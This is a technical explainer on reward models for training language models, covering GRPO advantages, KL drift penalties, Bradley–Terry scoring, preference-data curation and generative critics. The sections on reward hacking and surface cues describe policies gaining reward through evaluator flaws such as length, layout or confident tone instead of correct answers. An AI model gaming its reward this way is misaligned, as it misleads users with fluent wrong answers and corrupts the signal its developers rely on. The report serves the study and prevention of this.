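# Three forms of reward model for reinforcement learning: Bradley–Terry rankers, generative critics, and thinking or agentive evaluators

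## What a reward model does when a language model is trained

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and the language model learns from those scores. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. By then the language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to follow instructions from worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The approach became widely known with ChatGPT as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model then does the scoring, because a training run produces far more answers than people could read.

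Reward models produce the score in different ways. A Bradley–Terry reward model, the original kind in RLHF, learns from such comparisons to give each answer a single number. A generative critic is itself a language model and writes out its verdict, usually after a critique. A thinking evaluator reasons at length before giving its verdict, and an agentive evaluator works in several steps with tools such as code execution or search. The choice matters because the language model learns to produce whatever scores highly, including mistakes.

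### The training loop

Suppose a user asks what is owed after three years on a $2,000 loan at 6% a year, compounded monthly, with no repayments. Answer A is fluent and well laid out. It explains that 6% of $2,000 is $120 a year and arrives at $2,360, which is wrong because it is simple interest. Answer B is one terse line with the correct figure, $2,393.36.

The language model being trained is called the policy. In each round, the policy receives a batch of prompts, including the loan question, and writes one or more answers to each. The reward model takes in a prompt and answer together and returns a reward. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights to make answers that did better than expected more likely and those that did worse less likely. The adjusted policy writes new answers in the next round. A run often repeats this process for thousands or millions of batches, according to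 Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

"Better than expected" needs a yardstick, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they get one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on which many early RLHF projects built, trains an extra network to predict the reward, typically one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with that network. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and measures each one against the rest:

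$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *r* is an answer's reward, *G* is the number of answers in the group, and *A* is the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer gets the same advantage. A clipping rule, taken from PPO, limits how far a single update can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers.

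If the policy answers the loan question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight answers were right, its advantage would be about +2.65. If all eight were right or all eight were wrong, every reward would equal the mean, and the rewards would contribute nothing to the update.

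Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Lambert explains that the division inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, since the standard deviation there is small. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which would leave the lone right answer above with an advantage of 0.875. But the variant then gives less weight to a prompt with one success in eight, which may be the kind of hard case from which the policy has most to learn.

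GRPO uses only the order of the answers in a group and the relative spacing of their scores, so adding ten points to every score or doubling them all changes nothing. This is convenient for the reward model, but it also means that an error that looks small can do real damage. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes a system for training tool-using models, warns that ordinary accuracy figures can hide scrambled rankings within a group and advantages with the wrong sign. If a reward model wrongly places A above B and those are the only two answers, the update pushes the policy towards simple interest as strongly as a correct ranking would have pushed it away.

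### Reward hacking and the drift penalty

The reward is an indirect measure of the quality that the developer wants. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the model is a learned approximation of data that capture human preferences incompletely. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward through flaws in the evaluator rather than through better answers. If a reward model tends to score polished prose highly, more answers like A will raise the reward on the loan question without giving anyone a correct balance.

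Longer training makes this worse. As the policy changes, its answers resemble the reward model's training text less and less, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) make this point in their survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. According to the Manning edition of Lambert's book, the results can include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches an extremely wrong answer. Errors of the last kind should worry developers more than gibberish, because a quick look at the output will not catch them.

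The traditional safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtracts a measure of the distance between the two:

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term on the right is the reward model's score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, multiplied by a coefficient β that controls how heavily drift is penalized. To estimate the divergence, the training software takes text the policy has just produced and compares its log-probability under the policy and under the reference model. The penalty is largest for text that has become much more likely than it was at the start. The original form of GRPO puts the penalty directly into the training objective rather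 than into the rewards, and *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.

Many current training recipes leave the penalty out. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) noted that many GRPO implementations set β to zero. In 2026, in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert listed several recipes for tool-using models that omit the penalty. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference model. When Lambert's group trained TMax, a model that works in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out of the final recipe.

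Drift still matters, because neither part of Lambert's explanation makes a learned judge any harder to exploit. The first part is that rewards from a checking program are much less prone to over-optimisation than rewards from a learned model. The second is that long tool-using runs have made a different instability more prominent, a mismatch between the policy that generates the answers and the policy being updated, and developers now aim their safeguards at that mismatch.

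Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert separates this from rejection sampling, in which the developer then fine-tunes the model on the winning answers. Best-of-N is a common baseline for reinforcement learning and has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the reward model is flawed, a larger N creates more chances for a persuasive wrong answer to get the highest score.

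### What a checking program can and cannot judge

Some tasks do not need a learned judge. A rule-based verifier is a program that checks an answer mechanically, for instance by running a test suite on code or comparing a final number with a known result. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a typical reward formula, which gives 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise, and computes the GRPO advantage directly from that reward. If the reference is $2,393.36, a verifier would need very little computation to pass B and fail A, however fluent A is.

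The verifier needs a reference answer to compare with the response. A developer can supply one for each textbook problem, but a user who asks about a loan does not provide one, and a letter to a landlord or a meeting summary has no single correct text. Even on the loan question, the verifier checks only the number. B gives the right balance but does not explain it, so it would be little help to a user who wanted to understand compound interest.

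Verifiers also make mistakes on the tasks they are designed to check. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (Wang, 2025) cites a study of mathematical reasoning showing that they often reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the reference has "3 hours". The answers they accept are usually right. Reward models tend to accept wrong answers instead, so the two can complement each other. *DeepSeekMath* is an early case of overlap between them. It used rule-based correctness labels for its mathematics problems to train a reward model, which then scored the answers.

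Some training systems now combine rule-based checks with scoring by a model. The router in *AgentOmnia* sends each attempt to rule-based checks, to scoring against a rubric (a written list of criteria), or to both, depending on what the developers have recorded about the task. A model has to apply the rubrics, which cover criteria that "resist direct matching".

### How each form would judge the loan answers

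Without a reference answer, the three forms would evaluate the pair in different ways. A Bradley–Terry model might give A a score of 1.9 and B a score of 1.2. These figures are invented, but the result is plausible if the people who supplied the comparisons liked full explanations. A reader could not tell from the scores alone whether the arithmetic had affected them.

A generative critic would write a few sentences about the answers before choosing one. Ideally, it would point out that A calculates interest only on the original $2,000, though the question specifies monthly compounding. But it could also praise A's clear layout and miss the error.

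A thinking evaluator would first solve the problem itself, using a monthly rate of 0.5% over 36 months, and then compare both answers with its result. An agentive evaluator could run `2000 * 1.005**36` in a code interpreter, get 2393.36, and choose B based on that result.

### Outcome scores and process scores

Reward models also differ in how much of an answer they score. An outcome reward model scores whether the end result is right, while a process reward model scores each step, so it could mark A down at the line that calculates three years' interest as three times $120. Pan and colleagues treat this distinction as independent of the model's architecture, and either kind of score can come as a bare number or at the end of a written assessment.

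An outcome score is simple to set up, but it gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Process scores give the policy more to learn from, and GRPO can use them by setting each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards for the current step and those after it. However, step labels are hard to get. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes human annotation of steps as expensive and automatic annotation as unreliable, and cites DeepSeek's experience that in large-scale reinforcement learning the extra computation outweighed the benefit.

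Writers use the term "outcome reward model" in different ways. Lambert follows the stricter usage, in which the model predicts at every token how likely the answer is to end up correct. Others use the term for any model that predicts whether an answer is correct. Lambert still considers a model Bradley–Terry if it is trained with the usual comparison loss on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

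### Other ways of dividing the field

The division into three forms is for convenience, and many researchers classify reward models differently. *RRC* (2026) recognises two mainstream types: discriminative models, which output a score through a regression-style architecture, and generative models, which write their judgement as text. It treats reasoning judges as a development within the second type. Pan and colleagues use the same two classes for learned reward models, alongside rule-based rewards and "self-reward", where the policy supplies its own feedback. Zhong and colleagues add a third class, implicit reward models, in which the reward is derived from the probabilities that a language model assigns to answers, without a separate judge.

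Other three-way schemes divide generative evaluators by whether they were trained to evaluate. Wang separates general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges from models trained specifically to write critiques and scores, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It classifies RM-R1 and J1, two judges trained to reason before deciding, as generative reward models, along with judges that use rubrics.

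There is a good argument for these schemes, because a thinking evaluator is by construction a generative critic: it is a language model that gives its verdict as text. The difference between a long critique and reasoning is a matter of degree. The boundary between Bradley–Terry rankers and generative critics is also blurry. Some discriminative models learn from individual ratings or right-or-wrong labels rather than comparisons, and Pan and colleagues classify a model as generative even when it writes no critique and its score is simply the probability it gives to the word "yes".

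This report treats thinking and agentive evaluators as a separate form for practical reasons. Developers usually train these evaluators with reinforcement learning, the evaluators use far more computation on each verdict, and an agentive evaluator can bring in evidence, such as a program's output, that is in neither the answer nor the judge's own text.

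## Bradley–Terry models: one number learned from comparisons

The oldest form of reward model is based on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people can compare but cannot easily measure, such as the taste of food. Ernst Zermelo had devised the same model in the 1920s to rate chess players, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023).

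### From taste tests to preference probabilities

Bradley and Terry supposed that every item has a hidden strength, a positive number *p*. A judge who has to choose between items *i* and *j* picks *i* with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, applied the formula to a taste test of four versions of one product. From 372 comparisons, he estimated strengths of 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. No taster compared the third version with the fourth, but the strengths predict that tasters would pick the third about 62% of the time. A reward model must also predict preferences between answers that nobody has compared, since annotators (the people who label the comparisons) can see only a tiny fraction of the answers that a policy might write.

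A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so it is convenient to write each strength as an exponential, *p* = e^*r*, and let the network produce *r*. The formula then becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Take the two loan answers again: A is fluent and wrong, B terse and right. Suppose that a reward model partway through its training gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator would choose A 69% of the time.

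Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen arguments for this formula. One of the simplest is that odds should multiply. If people favour A over B by two to one, and B over some third answer by three to one, they should favour A over the third answer by six to one. Requiring this of every trio of answers leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Another argument assumes that each time annotators read an answer, they perceive its true quality plus a random error, and that they choose whichever answer seems better at that moment. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out this argument with errors from a Gumbel distribution, which produce the logistic curve. Normally distributed errors produce a rival model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice, so the exact curve matters much less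 than whether each answer has a single strength at all.

### The loss and its gradient

The training data consist of prompts, each with an answer that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. The developer looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole set is a product over all the pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise. For one pair, with prompt *x*, chosen answer *y_c* and rejected answer *y_r*, it is

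$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The loss is log 2, or about 0.693, when the two scores are equal, and it falls towards zero as the chosen answer's score rises further above the rejected answer's.

If the annotator chose A, the model had given that choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator checked the arithmetic and chose B, the model had given that choice only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. The gradient determines what happens next. Writing Δ for the chosen score minus the rejected score,

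$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_c} = -(1 - \sigma(\Delta)), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_r} = 1 - \sigma(\Delta)$$

With B as the chosen answer, Δ is −0.8 and the factor 1 − σ(Δ) is 0.69. Training moves weights against the gradient, so it pushes B's score up and A's score down with equal force. If A had been chosen instead, the directions would be reversed and the force would be only 0.31.

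Labels that the model already predicts therefore change it little. With B four points ahead, the force would be 0.018 if the annotator chose B, but 0.982 in the wrong direction if the annotator chose A by mistake. A mistaken label does the most damage where the model was confidently right, which is one reason the quality of the comparisons matters so much.

### Why a single score means nothing by itself

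Adding 10 to both loan scores leaves their difference at 0.8, so the probability, loss and gradient stay the same. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant can differ between prompts. A reward model could score every loan answer around 5 and every poem around −3 without this offset affecting the loss. A score of 5 is therefore not a mark out of ten, and these scores are not evidence that the loan answers are better than the poems.

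Developers who want a score of zero to mean something have to choose the zero point. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shifted the scores so that human-written example answers averaged zero. This step is unnecessary with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.

The spacing between scores carries information. Doubling both loan scores would widen the gap to 1.6 and raise A's predicted chance to 83%. But the gap measures how predictably annotators choose one answer, not how much better that answer is. If 99 annotators in 100 reject an answer because it misspells the user's name, the fitted gap is about 4.6. If only 60 in 100 reject an answer because it gives the wrong loan balance, the gap is about 0.4. A policy trained on these scores would gain far more reward from fixing the spelling than from correcting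 the balance.

The formula also assumes that every comparison is equally noisy, which is an odd assumption for a dataset that mixes arithmetic with poetry. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model of uncertain rewards, which requires fixing the spread of the noise at the same value for all pairs.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

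The network that produces *r* is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. That layer normally converts the hidden state, a long list of numbers inside the model, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The replacement is a linear head, which multiplies the hidden state by a single list of weights and returns one number. Lambert explains that the head normally takes the hidden state at the last token as input. In a model that processes text from left to right, only that position has information about the entire prompt and answer.

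Developers usually train the rest of the network along with the head, most often for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Training only the head takes less compute and can work on a small scale. *OR Else* (2026) froze a compressed Llama model with one billion parameters and trained only a slightly larger head, of about a million parameters, on 8,000 pairs.

During training, the network scores each answer in a pair separately, and only the loss function compares the two scores. After training, the model reads one prompt and one answer and returns a number in a single pass, which takes little compute. But it cannot compare an answer with the alternatives, so the answer gets the same reward whatever they were. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, lists this as a limitation.

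### Several answers, margins and rankings

Annotators work faster if they rank several answers at once. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses fixed this, and it also saved computation because the network had to run on each answer only once.

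A ranking can also enter the loss whole. The Plackett–Luce model treats it as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. For *K* answers in order of preference,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

If a third loan answer, C, has a score of 0, A has a 57% chance of coming first, and B then has a 60% chance of beating C, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 34%. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Lambert notes that the developers of Starling, an early family of RLHF models, trained their reward model with a loss of this kind.

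Some datasets record how much better the chosen answer is. For Llama 2, Meta used this information by subtracting a margin *m* from the score difference Δ, giving the loss −log σ(Δ − *m*). Suppose an annotator rates B at 5 and A at 2, a margin of 3, and the reward model already scores B higher by 0.8. The loss is 0.37 without the margin and 2.31 with it, so training goes on pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that the benefit shrank as training grew. According to Lambert, no modification of the basic loss has become standard.

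Every version handles ties poorly. If an annotator thinks two answers are equally good but has to choose one, the loss pushes their scores apart. Even when the model scores them equally, the gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.5. The effect cancels only if annotators make the opposite choice about as often on similar pairs.

### When annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree. In OpenAI's project, the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. An earlier attempt at the method, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reported 38% agreement with its labellers on one task and 46% on another, where guessing would have given 25%.

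The Bradley–Terry model allows for some disagreement between annotators because it predicts probabilities, but disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can be. If every pair were equally contentious, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 84% of annotators were on the majority side for each pair, and a perfect reward model would match a randomly chosen annotator about 84% of the time. OpenAI's reward models were 72.4% accurate for annotators whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% accurate for other annotators.

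Disagreement does more harm when it reflects different tastes. Bradley repeats an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. One judge chose the first diet's pork in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. Pooling their choices largely cancelled out the judges' clear preferences, so the statisticians could not distinguish the three diets.

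A reward model does this pooling on a huge scale. Suppose that in one group of annotators, 60% always want an explanation of the loan calculation and 40% always want just the figure, while in another group, every annotator picks the explanation 60% of the time. With one comparison from each annotator, both groups produce the same data and hence the same scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal such hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse, because the explanation's higher score favours explaining the calculation to everybody, including the 40% of the first group who wanted just the figure.

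### Preferences that run in a circle

A single score also forces preferences into a ranking. If A scores above B and B above C, then A has to score above C. But a group's majority preferences can break this rule even when each member's preferences follow it. This is known as the Condorcet paradox, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) starts from it. Suppose one third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair.

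One person can also have circular preferences if different qualities decide different comparisons. Bradley saw something similar in food tests. His model usually fitted well, but when it failed, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

AI labels have the same weakness, which matters because many developers now use language models to produce preference data. In tests on long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found circular verdicts in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Some of these circles could be due to chance, an objection that *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) addresses with a stricter test. Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Language models' own preferences, on sets that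 included moral dilemmas, violated this rule by more than sampling noise could explain. That experiment did not concern the quality of answers, so it is only indirect evidence about labels for reward models.

Researchers have built alternatives that can represent circles. A model that reads both answers together can do it, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), avoids this by giving each answer a list of numbers instead of one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combine the two approaches:

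$$s(y_i, y_j) = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^{\top} W v_j$$

The first term is the usual difference between scores. In the second, each answer has a vector *v*, and the matrix *W* ensures that swapping the answers reverses the sign. If three answers' vectors are equally spaced around a circle, this term can rank each answer above the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. Huang and colleagues show that the General Preference Model alone can fail to represent an answer that beats every answer in such a cycle, but the combined model can represent it by giving that answer a high enough *r*.

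The practical gain so far is small. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer, Huang and colleagues report an improvement of 1.23% with a two-billion-parameter base model, and they highlight the part of the test that deals with ties. Using the method also means losing the convenience of one reward per answer. The inability to represent circular preferences is a real flaw in Bradley–Terry theory, but the evidence suggests that it isn't what limits the performance of most Bradley–Terry models.

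### How length, layout and tone earn points

A more damaging problem is that the model can lower its loss by using anything that helps predict the labels. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A model that scored answers only by length could reduce its average loss from 0.693 to 0.673 without learning anything about quality. A confident tone or neat headings will also raise an answer's score if annotators tend to prefer them.

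The mathematics of the linear head makes the process easy to see. If the score is the head's weights *w* multiplied by the hidden state *h*, each training step changes the weights in proportion to

$$(1 - \sigma(\Delta))\,(h_c - h_r)$$

The head therefore shifts towards the features that the chosen answers have more of than the rejected ones. Length and layout are easy for a network to detect. Detecting that A has used simple interest is harder, because the network would have to compute 36 months of compounding, or something close to it, in a single pass without writing out any steps. When the easy feature and the hard one usually favour the same answer, the head can learn to rely mostly on the easy one.

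Earlier work cited in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) showed that many reward models depended heavily on answer length. The RM-Bench benchmark measures the wider problem by varying the style of right and wrong answers. The better answer is also the more polished one in its easy condition, while the worse answer is more polished in its hard condition, as in the loan example. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a range of reward models on it in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and a selection of their accuracy figures shows how much style can matter.

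| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The first model in the table, one of the best open reward models of 2024, scored below the 50% expected from guessing when polish and substance conflicted. OffsetBias tuned its model on data designed to remove such biases. That model's score drops less from easy to hard pairs, partly because it is lower on the easy ones. The last two models come from a much larger effort to improve the data.

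### Curating 40 million comparisons

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI suspected that poor data limited open reward models more than the loss function did. Sixteen of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. Several groups had modified the loss for a 27-billion-parameter model without beating the plain version on average. The team therefore kept the Bradley–Terry loss, collected 40 million pairs from public sources and used 26 million of them.

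In the first stage, human annotators checked a small set of pairs under a detailed protocol. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and run code with a language model's help before judging it. The team called these labels gold. Language models labelled a larger set, using similar gold pairs as examples, and the team trained a reward model on the result. They then tested the reward model on the gold pairs, looked for new pairs similar to those it had got wrong or predicted with low confidence, and had the language models label those too. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs.

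In the next stage, which was automatic, the best reward model so far checked the existing labels on tens of millions of remaining pairs. A pair could be kept if the model's preference matched its label, and language models were used to evaluate the rest. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check.

The resulting models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. Even the version with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2. Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental version of the Llama model on the 26 million curated pairs plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed. It reached 88.6, so many of the discarded pairs had apparently been labeled the wrong way round.

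Smaller experiments showed where the improvement came from. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model at all. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, which could be noise. Human checking helped, but how much depended on what the annotators had to work with:

| How people checked the added pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no added pairs | 71.0 |
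| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 |
| With notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Full protocol, including search and other tools | 74.2 |

An annotator with a calculator is much more likely to choose B on the loan question, and the reward model can learn only from the annotator's choice. But data quality is only part of the explanation. The two 8-billion-parameter models learned from the same 26 million pairs, yet the one built on Llama scored 16 points higher than the one built on Qwen3 in RM-Bench's hard condition.

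### Adding ratings for separate qualities

Another response to surface cues is to ask annotators to rate correctness, helpfulness and verbosity separately, as well as choose between answers, so that the data can record that a long answer was also wrong. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train on choices and ratings at once. They presented the method, called SMORM, at ICLR in 2026.

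SMORM has one language model with two linear heads. The first gives the usual single score, and the second gives a rating for each quality. The training loss adds the two tasks together:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(w_S^{\top}(h_c - h_r)\big) + \big\lVert W_M^{\top} h - \mathbf{a} \big\rVert^2$$

The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is the squared error between the predicted ratings and the annotators' ratings **a**. The two parts can use different prompts and answers, which is useful because detailed ratings are much scarcer than simple choices. Both heads use the same hidden state, so training on the ratings pushes the network to represent correctness and verbosity separately. This can improve the single score even if the developer ignores the second head after training.

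On RewardBench, adding 20,000 rated answers to 40,000 comparisons raised the single-score head's result from 64.2 to 71.0 with a two-billion-parameter base model. With 400,000 comparisons and a larger set of ratings written by GPT, the gain was smaller, from 68.2 to 72.8. Training on comparisons also improved the ratings head. With a seven-billion-parameter base and the smaller datasets, the average of the separate ratings scored 79.9 after joint training, compared with 66.0 when the ratings head trained alone. After learning how to weight the ratings, a model of that size scored 89.0, slightly above the 88.8 of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings.

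Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high single score guarantees a reasonable average rating, assuming that the answers people choose tend to have higher ratings overall. This assumption is plausible for most data but least safe in cases like the loan question, where annotators may choose the answer that a careful rater would mark down.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments give a reason to prefer several ratings to a correction for length alone. They compared SMORM with ODIN, an earlier method that trains separate scores for quality and length. When they trained policies on unfamiliar prompts, answer quality, as measured by a larger reward model, fell with ODIN but kept rising with SMORM. Even when a policy can't raise its reward by writing more, it can still do so through layout or tone. But ratings don't replace a large, clean set of comparisons. On RM-Bench, joint training raised the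 7-billion-parameter model's ratings head from 52.0 to 64.4, while Skywork's best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the curated pairs alone averaged 92.8.

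## Generative critics: a verdict reached in writing

Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, a generative critic keeps the part of the language model that produces text, so it can analyze an answer in writing before judging it. Some critics write only one word, while others set out criteria, discuss every answer and then give scores.

### One word and its probability

The shortest verdict is a single token. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to read a problem and a proposed solution and answer whether the solution was correct. They used ordinary next-token prediction, with "Yes" as the target for correct solutions and "No" for incorrect ones. The score is the probability of "Yes". If that probability is 0.8 for loan answer A and 0.7 for B, the verdict on both is "Yes", but A scores higher.

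Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, applied the idea to pairs. Their model reads two answers together and replies with one letter if the first is better and another if the second is. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer *y*, so GRAM compares *y* with a reference answer that a language model has written for the same prompt. It does this in both orders and averages the results:

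$$r(x, y) = \frac{P(\text{first is better} \mid y, y_{\text{ref}}) + P(\text{second is better} \mid y_{\text{ref}}, y)}{2}$$

If the model gives loan answer B an 80% chance of being better when B comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second, B's reward is 0.6.

GRAM's training does not aim for complete certainty. Under a technique called label smoothing, the target is 90% for the preferred answer's letter and 10% for the other. Let Δ be the difference between the two letters' logits, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. With ε = 0.1, the loss works out as

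$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon \Delta$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises a wide gap. The sum is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.9, at a gap of about 2.2, so a mistaken label cannot push the model towards ever greater confidence. A one-word critic is thus close to a Bradley–Terry model. The main difference is that GRAM computes Δ from both answers together, so its preferences between pairs need not fit a single ranking.

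Before training on preferences, GRAM learned to write two different answers to each prompt, a stage that needs no labels. Built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, GRAM averaged 11.0 points more on RewardBench than a scalar model trained on the same preference data, and 5.1 points more than a plain generative model. In a preliminary comparison without the extra stage, the scalar model did better on test pairs from the same source as the training data, but the generative model did better on unfamiliar ones, which is useful when the policy drifts during reinforcement learning. GRAM still gives its verdict in one word, so it cannot first write out a calculation such as 36 months of compound interest.

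### A critique before the number

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLoud, a reward model with two heads, one that writes text and one that returns a number. CLoud takes a prompt and one answer and writes a critique. The numeric head then scores the answer, using the critique as part of its input.

CLoud learned to write critiques by imitating those of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. It then wrote its own critiques of the training answers, and its numeric head learned from these with the Bradley–Terry loss. Training the head on the larger model's critiques instead significantly reduced accuracy on RewardBench, presumably because the head learned to rely on better critiques than it would get in use.

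CLoud was more accurate than ordinary reward models on RewardBench, by 4.65 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter base model and 5.84 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. Its advantage was smaller when the models picked the best of 16 answers, where CLoud's picks beat a fixed opponent 1.84 and 0.89 percentage points more often, respectively. The judge was the same Llama model that had supplied the critiques and the preference labels.

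A company training the strongest model available has no stronger one to imitate. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes Critic-RM, a system that filters a model's own critiques instead. Critic-RM samples several critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. It keeps a pair of answers for training only if the answer that people chose has the higher average score. The same language model then either summarises the critiques of each answer or grades them and keeps the best.

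This filter discards hard cases. If A's polish usually misleads the model, its critiques of the loan answers will contradict the label, and the filter will remove the pair from the training set, even though the model could have learned a lot from it.

Critique writing improves over several passes through varied examples, whereas reward models often overfit after one. Critic-RM therefore trains only on critiques at first and shifts the weight towards the Bradley–Terry loss during the final pass. The researchers report accuracy 3.7% to 7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and prompted judges.

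### Writing out the verdict as well

Other critics have no numeric head and write the score or choice as text. In 2023, many researchers began to do this by prompting an existing language model, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. This requires no further training, but Ankner and colleagues noted in 2024 that such judges generally did worse than trained reward models at predicting preferences.

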